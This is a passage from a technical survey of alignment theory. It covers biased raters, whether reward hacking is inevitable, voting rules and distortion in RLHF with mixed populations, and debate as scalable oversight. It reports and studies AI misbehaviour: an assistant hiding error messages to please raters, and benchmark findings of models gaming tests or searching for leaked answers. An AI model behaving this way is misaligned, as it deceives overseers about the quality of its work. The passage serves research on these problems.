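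A developer who knew exactly what raters believe when they see each log could correct for this by using the rater's low opinion of empty logs and the 10% to work out how bad a hidden failure is. But some ambiguity can remain, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden. If the rater considers the two possibilities equally likely and values the log at 10 points, each could be worth 10, or success could be worth 0 if errors were set to be shown and 20 if they were set to be hidden. If the latter is true, the assistant should always hide errors, and no comparison based on logs can rule that out.

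Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater on two installation tasks, each with two settings. Ordinary RLHF never learned the best policy. The corrected version learned it in three of the four cases, though they attribute one success to luck because the feedback was ambiguous there too. They also prove that where no ambiguity remains, a small error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the learned values. This is more encouraging than the result on discount rates, but real raters differ in what they believe, and nobody can list their beliefs about every possible log.

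### Raters who are biased in some situations

Raters may also see everything and still judge some kinds of answer badly. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) considers raters who are biased on a fraction α of situations, with bias of strength ε. According to the abstract, a learner "needs exponentially many samples" to tell which of two reward functions is the true one, unless it has a "calibration oracle" that identifies the situations where feedback is unreliable. With the oracle, the number of questions it needs is proportional to 1/(αε²).

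The theorem in the paper's third version doesn't support the exponential claim. It states that after n questions the learner's loss is still at least

(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ ≈ 8ε²

The theorem allows the loss to shrink exponentially as the number of questions n grows, so it requires only about ln(γ/4η)/(8αε²) questions to bring the loss down to η. Suppose raters are biased in 1% of situations (α = 0.01), with ε = 0.1, γ = 0.25 and η = 0.01. The learner then needs at least about 2,300 questions without the oracle, while Gaikwad's method uses about 16,000 with it. Both numbers grow like 1/(αε²), so the theorems don't show that the oracle saves any questions.

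Knowing where the raters are biased can still save people's time. They are biased in only about 160 of those 16,000 situations. If a learner checks with the oracle first, people need to judge only those 160.

A problem in the setup makes the learner's position worse than the theorem suggests. Suppose the biased 1% are medical questions, and raters prefer a confident answer to a cautious one 60% of the time. Confident answers may be better, in which case the raters are right 60% of the time, or cautious answers may be better, in which case they are wrong 60% of the time. Gaikwad's rule for generating replies gives the same 60% in both cases, although the proof assumes that the replies differ. A million replies would establish the 60% to within about a tenth of a percentage point but wouldn't show which answers are better. The values aren't identifiable, so no sample bound applies, exponential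 or otherwise.

The oracle doesn't solve this by itself either. If it reports only that raters are unreliable on medical questions, the direction of their errors is still unknown. But developers would know where to look for other evidence, and could ask doctors to judge the answers to those questions.

A learner and a biased rater may agree perfectly. Suppose a rater would prefer cautious answers if she knew more medicine, but currently scores confident ones higher. Suppose also that a reward model trained on her scores reproduces them exactly. The two agree with ε = 0, so no lower bound on communication has prevented agreement, but their scores misrepresent what she values.

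Outcomes can later correct the raters' judgments of fact, as when Maria finds out that her software doesn't work. But no outcome can show whether she is competent and wants working software or anti-rational and doesn't, so choosing between the two requires an assumption about people.

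## Rare situations and the claim that reward hacking is inevitable

Even if people's feedback identified the right values in every situation they judged, an AI system would still meet situations that nobody had judged, and its reward model might be wrong about them. Reward hacking is scoring high on the learned reward while doing badly on the true one. Nayebi concludes from the agreement bounds that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because a finite number of samples will miss rare, high-loss states.

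### What Proposition 5 counts

The claim rests mainly on Proposition 5, which is about agents who learn each other's priors only by drawing random states from them. According to the proposition, some pairs of agents at prior distance ν must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before they send their first message. Suppose two priors are identical except that one gives a particular state a probability of one in a million and the other gives it zero. The samples look the same until that state turns up, which takes about a million draws.

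Nayebi then sets ν to about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, so the number of samples needed becomes about e^D. A task with 50 states would need about 5 × 10²¹ samples, which would take more than 160,000 years at a billion samples a second. But the exponential comes from the choice of ν, not from the number of states. If the 50 states were equally likely, each would turn up about once in 50 samples. A task with two states would need as many samples as Nayebi's 50-state task if one of them had a probability of e^(−50).

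### Agreeing without noticing a difference

Agents whose priors are this close may already agree. If scores lie between 0 and 1, two priors at distance ν give expected scores that differ by at most ν/2. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* proves the same bound for two agents whose probabilities for an event are common knowledge.

Evidence can magnify the difference, but only in unlikely cases. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that hackers control the account an email is going to, and an assistant thinks there is no chance. Sending the email scores 0 if hackers control the account and 1 otherwise. Before any evidence, the reviewer expects a score of 0.999999 and the assistant expects 1. A warning light always comes on for a hijacked account, and comes on by mistake one time in a million for a safe one. If both see the warning, the reviewer expects about 0.5 and the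 assistant still expects 1. This is a serious disagreement, but the reviewer thinks the warning has only about a two-in-a-million chance of appearing. Nayebi's criterion allows the disagreement unless δ is smaller than that.

The same holds in general. Evidence narrows the possibilities to a group of states, and the two expectations then differ by at most the group's share of ν divided by the group's probability. They can differ by more than ε only in groups whose probability is less than their share of ν divided by ε. The shares add up to ν, so these groups have a total probability below ν/ε.

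Agents with different evidence have to talk, but they can ignore such a small difference in priors and don't need the 1/ν samples. One agent can use the other's prior, and both can follow Aaronson's protocol as if they had always shared it. If this brings them within ε of each other with failure probability at most δ, returning to their own priors leaves them within 2ε and adds at most ν/ε to the probability of failure.

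So Proposition 5 measures how hard it is to notice a difference. It could measure how hard it is to agree only if the tolerances were so strict that ε times δ was no larger than about ν. Such strict tolerances may be reasonable, because small differences on a scale from 0 to 1 can represent enormous stakes. Hellman considers two people whose priors are less than a billionth apart. For both to expect more than a few pennies from a bet, they may have to stake billions of dollars. If one rare state is that much worse than all the others, a tolerance of 0.1 is far too coarse.

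### How a rare state becomes common

Nayebi cites Propositions 3 and 5 for the claim, but neither involves a reward model or a policy trained on one. Missing a rare state does little harm if the state stays rare. The argument for reward hacking therefore also depends on optimization making the state common.

Suppose an assistant's ordinary answers have a true score of 0.7, and the reward model scores them correctly. One answer in a million is faulty and has a true score of 0, but the reward model gives it 1. A developer who checks 100,000 random answers has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer. If the assistant kept writing the same mix of answers, the faulty ones would lower its average true score by less than a millionth of a point. But the reward model scores them 0.3 points higher than any other answer, so training on this reward favours them.

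RLHF penalizes a policy for straying from the original model, and β is the weight of that penalty. The policy with the best penalized score multiplies the original model's odds of a faulty answer by e^(0.3/β), so a smaller β favours faulty answers more strongly.

| β | Share of faulty answers | Average learned reward | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.0001% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
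| 0.1 | 0.002% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 2% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 77% | 0.93 | 0.16 |

The same reward model is nearly harmless at β = 0.1 and disastrous at β = 0.02.

Training may not find these policies. A run that tries 100,000 answers also has only a 10% chance of coming across a faulty one by luck, and a model can't learn to repeat an answer it never wrote. But a model that can work out how its answers are scored can search for the flaw instead of relying on luck.

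Reward hacking doesn't need rare states, either. The assistant that hid its error messages exploited something it could do at every installation.

### When a reward can't be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In its example, a robot cleans a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the robot earns a point for the attic and a point for the bedroom, no change in the rooms it cleans can raise its reward and lower the owner's. If it earns a point only for the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its reward and lowers the owner's.

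Even the reward for two rooms is hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it could either clean the kitchen every day or clean the attic every other day. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 point a day to the owner, and cleaning the attic every other day is worth 0.5. But the robot earns nothing for the kitchen, so it gets more reward by cleaning the attic.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including random ones, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The only exceptions are when the two reward functions rank all policies identically, or when one of them gives every policy the same average reward. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Outside these exceptions, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The result also holds when only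 nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

In his June 2026 talk, Nayebi states that no reward function is globally unhackable. This theorem supports that statement far better than Proposition 5, because it does not depend on rare states and applies to a house with three rooms.

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A single misranked pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable. A reward for washing dishes is hackable because an agent could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no dishwashing robot will discover that policy in training.

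An imperfect reward can be unhackable if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original condition for this. With only two policies, for instance, a reward that assigns them different values ranks them either correctly or in reverse, so the list has to be more varied. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who optimize a reward function must either restrict the available policies or limit optimization.

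Other definitions of reward hacking give more hopeful results. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the learned and true rewards are correlated. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the learned reward does worse than the base policy by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for correcting a reward function and proves that the corrected function isn't hackable in this sense, though the policy that is optimal for it may still fall short of the best possible policy by the true reward.

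### Low average error and high regret

A reward model can have a very low average error on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning a true score far below the best achievable. Suppose every state has probability at least p in the data, and the average error is e. The error in any one state is then at most e/p, so an agent that picks the state with the highest learned reward has regret of at most 2e/p. If p is one in a million, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires an average error below one in 20 million. The reward model in the example had an average error of one in a million, 20 times too large for the guarantee.

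The requirement is looser when people would be fully satisfied with many different outcomes. Cross and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that are certain to bring about the worst outcome once they are powerful enough. If people give a perfect score to 10,000 out of a million states, such an agent would have to undervalue all 10,000 and overvalue one of the worst states. Training that keeps the agent's values wrong in at most 1% of states therefore rules out such an agent. An agent with fewer errors could still do harm, for example if it gave a terrible state the same top score as the perfect ones and happened to choose the terrible one.

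Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the actions that an ordinary policy might take and picks at random from the top fraction, say the top 1%. This makes an action at most 100 times as likely as under the ordinary policy. An assistant built this way would write the faulty answers at most one time in 10,000, however highly the reward model scored them.

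### Measurements in recent models

Most of the recent measurements of reward hacking come from programming, where the reward is usually a set of tests instead of a learned function. A model hacks the tests if it passes them without doing the task properly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats hacking tests as a different mechanism from exploiting a learned reward. It also warns that the measured rates are specific to the tasks and the software around the model.

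Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where the highest rate was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *SpecBench* (2026), however, it raised its measured score without any real improvement in 84% of evaluations on one group of tasks. Part of the difference is probably due to what each benchmark counts, since a model can raise its score this way without trying to cheat. *SpecBench* also found that the gap between measured and real performance widened as models took more steps, as one would expect if optimization causes the gap.

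Other rates are lower. *EvilGenie* (2025) found hacking in 0.7% of attempts at its unambiguous tasks. It compares this with a study by the evaluator METR, in which GPT-5 hacked 18 of 789 more complex runs, or 2.3%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small Qwen model attempted a different kind of programming problem after reinforcement learning, and 14% of its solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks.

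Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave eight recent models 20 hard programming tasks, three times each, in an environment from which the answers had been removed. Nearly all the models searched for the answers. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model did so, and more models tended to search on harder tasks. Gui attributes this behavior to training environments that did leak the answers, where the models learned the shortcut. That is plausible, because every model had the same tools and instructions, but Gui did not examine how the models were trained.

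Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, did nothing that Gui considers cheating, although people had caught earlier Claude models looking up answers in this way. By the 3/p rule, sixty clean runs rule out only cheating rates above about 5%. Gui did not test OpenAI's models.

These models searched for a weakness in the scoring rather than reaching by chance a rare state that the developers' samples had missed, and some searched far more than others. Differences that large suggest that reward hacking depends heavily on how developers train a model, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed amount of reward hacking set by the number of states.

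### Concentrating on the situations that matter

Nayebi advises developers to concentrate oversight on safety-critical parts of the state space and to set separate tolerances for each. This is good advice whether or not reward hacking is inevitable. Suppose one answer in a million is faulty, and all the faulty answers are about drug doses, where they make up one answer in 100. A developer who samples 300 answers about doses has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty answer. The developer would need to sample three million answers to have the same chance if they were drawn from all subjects.

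Separate tolerances also expose disagreements that an overall average hides. The reviewer and the assistant agree about emails in general, but they are 0.5 apart on emails that trigger the warning. Neither has further evidence to offer, so to settle the disagreement, somebody has to collect data on hijacked accounts or decide whose prior to use.

Someone also has to know which situations are critical. Nayebi suggests adversarial sampling, a deliberate search for failures, but leaves the design of such methods to future work. Doctors could have identified drug doses as critical in advance. For hazards that no expert thinks of, developers can train a policy on the reward model and examine what it does, since optimization leads the policy toward states that the reward model scores too highly. This finds flaws much faster than random sampling, but only those that the policy has reached, and a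 more capable policy may reach others.

Developers could also train a filter to pick out critical situations automatically, but the filter will make mistakes too. Suppose it catches 99% of the faulty answers, and people correct the reward model's scores for those. The faulty answers it misses make up only one in 100 million of the original model's answers. But if developers then lower β to 0.015, the best policy by the corrected reward produces these missed answers 83% of the time.

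## When people want different things

Most of the results so far assume that feedback comes from one person, or from people with the same values. But developers collect it from thousands of people, who often disagree. Some disagreements would disappear if everyone knew the same facts, and others would remain.

### Facts and ends

Suppose a town council asks an assistant whether to publish residents' letters about a new road, with their names. Maria puts privacy first and scores publication at 0.2, while Jonas puts openness first and scores it at 0.9. Both have read every letter and expect the same consequences, so when they share their scores, neither learns anything that would change their own. Aumann's theorem doesn't imply that their scores should match, because it applies to two people's estimates of the same quantity. Here the quantities are different, and Maria and Jonas agree that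 publication is worth 0.2 to her and 0.9 to him.

In Nayebi's framework, each task has one objective that all the agents try to estimate, and the agents differ only in their priors and evidence. One way to fit Maria and Jonas into this framework is to give each a separate objective. They then reach agreement in two messages, but the council still doesn't know whether to publish.

Another way is to assume that one value in fact matters more. If privacy does, publication scores 0.2, and if openness does, it scores 0.9. Maria is 95% sure of privacy, so she expects 0.235. Jonas is 95% sure of openness, so he expects 0.865. This is a fair model of people who think the question has a right answer and would change their minds for a good argument. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common voting rules as maximum likelihood estimators*, describe a similar view of voting, in which one outcome is correct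 and each vote is a noisy perception of it. But assuming a right answer is a poor model of people who simply want different things. They have no evidence to exchange, so they would repeat their two numbers forever, like the reviewer and the assistant who disagreed about an email's recipient.

The objective could also be a summary of everyone's satisfaction. Maria and Jonas can easily agree that publication has an average score of 0.55. But suppose publishing the letters without names is worth 0.5 to each of them. Publishing the names is then better if the objective is the average score, but leaving them out is better if the objective is the less satisfied person's score. The agreement bounds measure how hard it is to estimate an objective after somebody has chosen it, whereas Maria and Jonas disagree about which one to choose.

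Nayebi also assumes that the agents are honest. That is reasonable if they all want the same estimate to be right, but someone with different goals may gain by exaggerating. Nayebi lists strategic misreporting among the factors that would make alignment harder in practice than in his framework.

### How many bits a vote takes

Voting is a common way to turn conflicting preferences into one decision. *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) gives upper and lower bounds on how much n voters must communicate to choose among m candidates under eleven rules. The bounds match for all but two rules, and *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) settles one of those two. The table covers four of the rules and ignores constants.

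| Rule | Who wins | Bits from all voters | Bits per voter for 1,000 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | n log m | 10 |
| Instant runoff | The last one left after repeatedly dropping the candidate with the fewest first places | n (log m)² | 100 |
| Bucklin | The first to reach a majority as the count adds second places, third places and so on | nm | 1,000 |
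| Borda | The candidate with the best average position | nm log m | 10,000 |

The amount of data sent grows in proportion to the number of voters, unlike Nayebi's N² bound, because voters report to a central count and don't have to agree with one another. A Borda vote by a million people on 1,000 answers takes only about 1.25 gigabytes. The main burden would be the work of voting, since each person would have to rank all 1,000 answers.

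Instant runoff avoids most of that work. Every voter first names a favourite. In each round, the candidate with the fewest supporters drops out, and only those supporters name a new favourite. With n voters and k candidates remaining, that candidate has at most n/k supporters, so an election that starts with m candidates needs at most n(1 + 1/m + 1/(m − 1) + … + 1/3) names in total. For 1,000 candidates, that is at most about seven names per voter on average.

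To prove that no other method does fundamentally better, de Panafieu and colleagues build a huge collection of elections that all have the same winner. For any two of them, replacing some ballots in one with the same voters' ballots from the other can change the winner. If the two elections produced the same messages, the mixed election would produce them too, and the count would give the wrong winner. Each election therefore needs its own sequence of messages, so the number of bits must be at least the logarithm of the number of elections.

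The amount of communication needed falls to n log m if the candidates lie on a line, such as answers ordered from cautious to blunt, and each voter has a favourite and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. As with learning one person's values, preferences with a simple structure take much less communication to convey.

### The ranking with the least disagreement

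Some rules are hard to compute even after all the votes are in. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that reverses as few of the raters' pairwise preferences as possible. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every ranking contradicts at least one majority preference. Each rater's ranking reverses four of the nine preferences and the other three possible rankings reverse five, so Kemeny's rule produces a three-way tie.

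With three answers, a computer has only six rankings to check. With 30 answers there are more than 10^32, and Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding the best ranking is NP-hard. If we draw an arrow from each answer to every answer it beats, a ranking has to reverse enough arrows to break every cycle. Reversing one arrow may break many cycles, and finding the smallest set to reverse is a well-known NP-hard problem.

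This seldom matters for AI developers, because the difficulty grows with the number of answers and people rarely rank more than a few at a time. Nine answers have 362,880 possible rankings, which a computer can check almost instantly. For longer lists, a simple approximation is to use the voter's ranking that has the least total disagreement with the others. It reverses at most twice as many preferences as the best ranking does.

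The three-way tie is a deeper problem, and its meaning depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose there is a correct ranking and each rater judges each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. Kemeny's ranking is then the most likely to be correct, and more raters would break the tie. But if the three raters represent equally large groups who want different things, adding more raters from those groups in equal numbers would not remove the cycle.

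### What RLHF does with a mixed group

Developers who use RLHF usually adopt a voting rule without choosing it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons from people with different preferences ranks the answers by Borda count, if people compare every pair equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The proof uses the fact that, at the maximum-likelihood scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so they also have more actual wins.

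Suppose three raters rank the answers in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B wins seven of its ten comparisons and A wins only six, because all five raters prefer B to C. The reward model therefore scores B highest. The three raters who want A can change this by pretending to prefer C to B. B then wins only four comparisons, and A scores highest with six. RLHF thus gives raters a reason to misreport what they want.

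Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 0.05 points because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain a full point. Mentioning the grant raises average value by 0.16 points. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of the comparisons, and RLHF trains the chatbot to leave the grant out.

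If the low-income students gained only 0.1 points, mentioning the grant would lower the average, but the comparisons would be exactly the same, so no learner could tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when differences between people are hidden, comparisons can't always identify which answer has the higher average value. They also show that RLHF normally ranks answers by their average value if those differences affect every answer like independent random noise from the same distribution.

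Hidden differences can also come from what raters were asked to judge. In the comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but an ordinary reward model isn't given the criterion used for each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model fitted to all the data scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for one fitted only to the harmlessness data. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer.

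Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign of hidden disagreement, and the developer can judge the answer by the low end of its range. One version reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### How much average value is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's distortion. This is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half the average value they could have had. They assume each person gives every answer a value from 0 to 1 and chooses between answers by their own Bradley-Terry rule, with the difference in value multiplied by β. This β measures how reliably people choose and is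 unrelated to the penalty in RLHF.

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited data. The proof uses a population in which the comparisons carry no information. For β = 5, suppose about 2.5% of people value answer a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses a, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every comparison comes out even and no method can pick out a. Yet its average value is 2.5 times that of any other answer.

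Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It treats training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to write the answers people prefer, and it looks for a policy that no rival beats on average. For the raters whose preferences formed a cycle, that policy picks each of the three answers a third of the time. The argument for its guarantee is short:

1. The learned policy wins at least half its comparisons against any rival, including the policy with the best average value.
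2. A policy with average value u beats one with average value v with probability at most 1/2 + β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve.
3. So u/4 is at least ℓv, and v/u is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the bound above.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning, the best possible | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
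| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes are what reveals how strongly they feel.

When the policy has to stay close to the original model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. For β = 10, suppose one person in 5,000 values answer b at 1 and the other answers at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly every comparison involves c, which beats both a and b almost every time. But b beats c slightly more often than a does, because of the few people who value b, so b gets a higher score than a. If the original model hardly ever writes c, and the policy has to stay too close to that model to start writing it, RLHF trains the policy to write b. The average value is then about 500 times lower than if the policy wrote a. Nash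 learning's guarantee still holds in this setting.

This example needs people to compare answers that are very different from what the original model writes. In ordinary RLHF, people usually compare the model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be then. They know only that the worst case is at least about β when β is large.

Using distortion as the measure also assumes that average value is the right goal and that a value of 0.5 means the same for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that giving more weight to strong preferences would help low-income students, but warn that it could be dangerous if the people with the most extreme preferences want something harmful.

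### The alignment trilemma

In November 2025, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, made a much broader claim, that no form of RLHF can be representative, tractable and robust at the same time. They define the three properties as follows:

- **Representativeness:** the learned estimate of a policy's average value to the population is within ε of the true average.
- **Tractability:** the number of samples and the computing time are at most polynomial in the size of the problem.
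- **Robustness:** if a disturbance, such as corrupted data or a new kind of user, is drawn at random, the policy's average value stays above some minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first definition requires far less than you would expect from its name. A policy that pleases 90% of people and ruins the rest is representative if the estimate of its average value is right. The definition is also easy to satisfy. If a random sample of people rate a policy from 0 to 1, about 18,400 ratings are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Sahoo and colleagues, however, say that global representation takes 10 to 100 million samples.

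With these definitions, the trilemma is false as a general statement. Suppose a policy gives the same polite refusal to every request, people value this at 0.5 on average under any disturbance, and the required minimum is 0.4. The policy is robust, and a survey makes it representative with little effort. The definitions allow this policy even though it is useless. To be a theorem, the trilemma would have to require a policy close to the best available.

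The abstract says that the paper proves a lower bound of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions of context. The main text calls its statement of the trilemma "informal" and supports it with rough estimates of the computation required, which don't match one another. The introduction divides 2^d by n, which elsewhere stands for the size of the population, so the bound gets smaller as the population grows. A later section instead multiplies the number of people by the number of possible disturbances. That section also correctly notes that finding the worst disturbance can be NP-hard, but the paper defines robustness in terms of random disturbances. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their "complexity sketches" may overstate the computation required.

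The paper's remaining argument is about practice. Developers who hire similar raters get consistent labels but a narrow range of values. If they recruit more widely, the labels conflict more, and it becomes harder to tell an unusual opinion from sabotage. These tensions are plausible, and more data would not necessarily remove them, but the paper doesn't measure them. It also puts current practice at 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, although Meta had collected 1.4 million by 2023. The distortion bound is a better-founded limit on representing a mixed population, because it is precisely defined and proved.

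### Serving groups separately

Sahoo and colleagues suggest relaxing the goals, for instance by concentrating on about 30 core values such as human rights, or by combining a universal safety module with regional ones. The second option is possible because people don't all have to get the same answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two possible answers and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats all users the same has an average value of 0.5, while a policy that depends on the user's type can achieve 1.

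Real groups overlap. One user may be a nurse, a parent and a Spanish speaker. With 20 such groups there are up to about a million combinations, too many to learn separately. Brodkey and colleagues' method keeps a separate policy for each group, combines those that apply to a given user, and updates them from that user's single comparison. It matches the best possible distortion bound in every group at once, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

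The guarantee can still require a lot of data. Suppose there are four possible answers and 20 groups, and we want to be 95% confident that no rival policy would beat the learned one by more than 55 to 45 in any group. The bound requires about 260,000 people from each group, or 26 million people in total if the smallest group contains 1% of users. The method may need far fewer in practice. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning with one policy for everyone.

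How much this helps depends on how well group membership predicts what people want. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the policy is free to give it, the distortion approaches 1. If group membership doesn't predict preferences at all, the old lower bound still applies. Grouping students by income would help the college chatbot, because it could then tell the right students about the grant.

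### Settling for a fair procedure

Giving Maria and Jonas separate answers doesn't help, because the council either publishes the names or it doesn't. Nayebi's advice to look for a small set of values that everyone shares doesn't settle this case either, since Maria and Jonas disagree about a single question. They might still accept a decision they dislike if it came from a procedure they consider fair, such as a vote of all the residents. Nash learning is a procedure of this kind. It doesn't require people to agree on what is good, and it guarantees that no other policy would win a majority of comparisons against the result.

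But people also have to agree on the procedure, which can determine the outcome. The five raters who chose between A, B and C would get A from a majority vote and B from a Borda count. Anyone who knows the preferences in advance can argue for whichever rule gives the result they want. People can agree on a rule more easily before they know which questions it will decide.

Voters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule doesn't use chance and any of three or more candidates can win, then either one voter always decides the outcome or some voter can sometimes gain by lying. Computational hardness can help here by making a useful lie difficult to find. Under instant runoff, finding one is NP-hard, even for a single voter who knows everyone else's ballot. As with Kemeny's rule, though, the difficulty comes from having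 many candidates, and a rater with three answers to rank has only five false rankings to try.

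## What a limited judge can check with help from AI

Voting rules and reward models both rely on people being able to judge the answers they see, but often people can't. Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell whether a long contract protects her client or whether a large program has a serious bug. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on such tasks scalable oversight, and several proposals use AI systems to help the judge.

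### Debate as a game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other. Each system answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training rewards each system for winning. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

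To estimate how much this could help, Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, the judge can solve the problems in P. If an AI system gives it an argument to check, the judge can solve the problems in NP. In a debate, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, take turns making statements. Alice can force a win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another statement, and so on until the judge decides in her favour. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a game of this kind with polynomially many moves, in which Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. If both play optimally, the judge can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE.

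Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a question with a very long answer. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven:

1. Alice has to divide her total between the numbers 0–7 and 8–15. She says 4 and 3.
2. Bob points to 8–15, where the true count is 2. Alice says there is one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15.
3. Bob points to 12–15. Alice says there is one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15.
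4. Bob points to 14–15. Alice says that 15 is the prime.
5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

Alice's numbers have to add up at every step, so if her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds instead of four. The judge still only adds counts and tests one number in the range for primality, although the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers. But Bob has to know which half has the false count, so he needs to know the true counts.

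Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two agents argued about which digit a picture showed by revealing pixels to a classifier. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity-class results as analogies, and don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### What other proposals could reach

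Hubinger (2020) applied the same test to other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He asked which problems a person limited to polynomial-time computation could trust a trained model to solve, if the model was optimal. The table includes a correction he published soon afterward.

| Proposal | How it works | Class it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | A model copies a person | P |
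| Debate | Two models argue in front of a person | PSPACE |
| Amplification | A model imitates a person who can put questions to the model | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | A person scores a model's work with help from trained models | EXP |
| Market making | One model predicts what a person will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Each debater can question copies of the other | NEXP |
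| Amplification or market making with pointers | People can refer to texts that are too long for them to read | All decidable problems |

Each proposal can solve all the problems in its class, and possibly more. Hubinger at first placed amplification and recursive reward modelling in PSPACE. In his original proof, the person simulates a program by copying its whole memory into every question, so the memory has to be short enough to read. In the corrected proof, the person asks only about single memory cells, such as what cell 12 contains at step 5,000. To answer, the person asks the model about the few cells at the previous step that determine the result. This works even for a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, because any step number fits in 100 bits. But the chain of questions is then 2¹⁰⁰ steps long, and the model has to answer as if somebody had worked through all of it.

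Cross-examination lets a limited judge check answers to problems in NEXP because it forces a debater to commit to an answer too long for anyone to read. Suppose Alice claims that a set of patterned tiles can cover a floor of 10⁶⁰ tiles with all edges matching. Bob asks one copy of Alice which tile goes in one place and another copy which tile goes next to it. Neither copy knows what he asked the other, so their answers will be consistent only if Alice has a fixed layout in mind. If no valid layout exists, every fixed layout has a mismatch somewhere, and Bob can win by asking about it.

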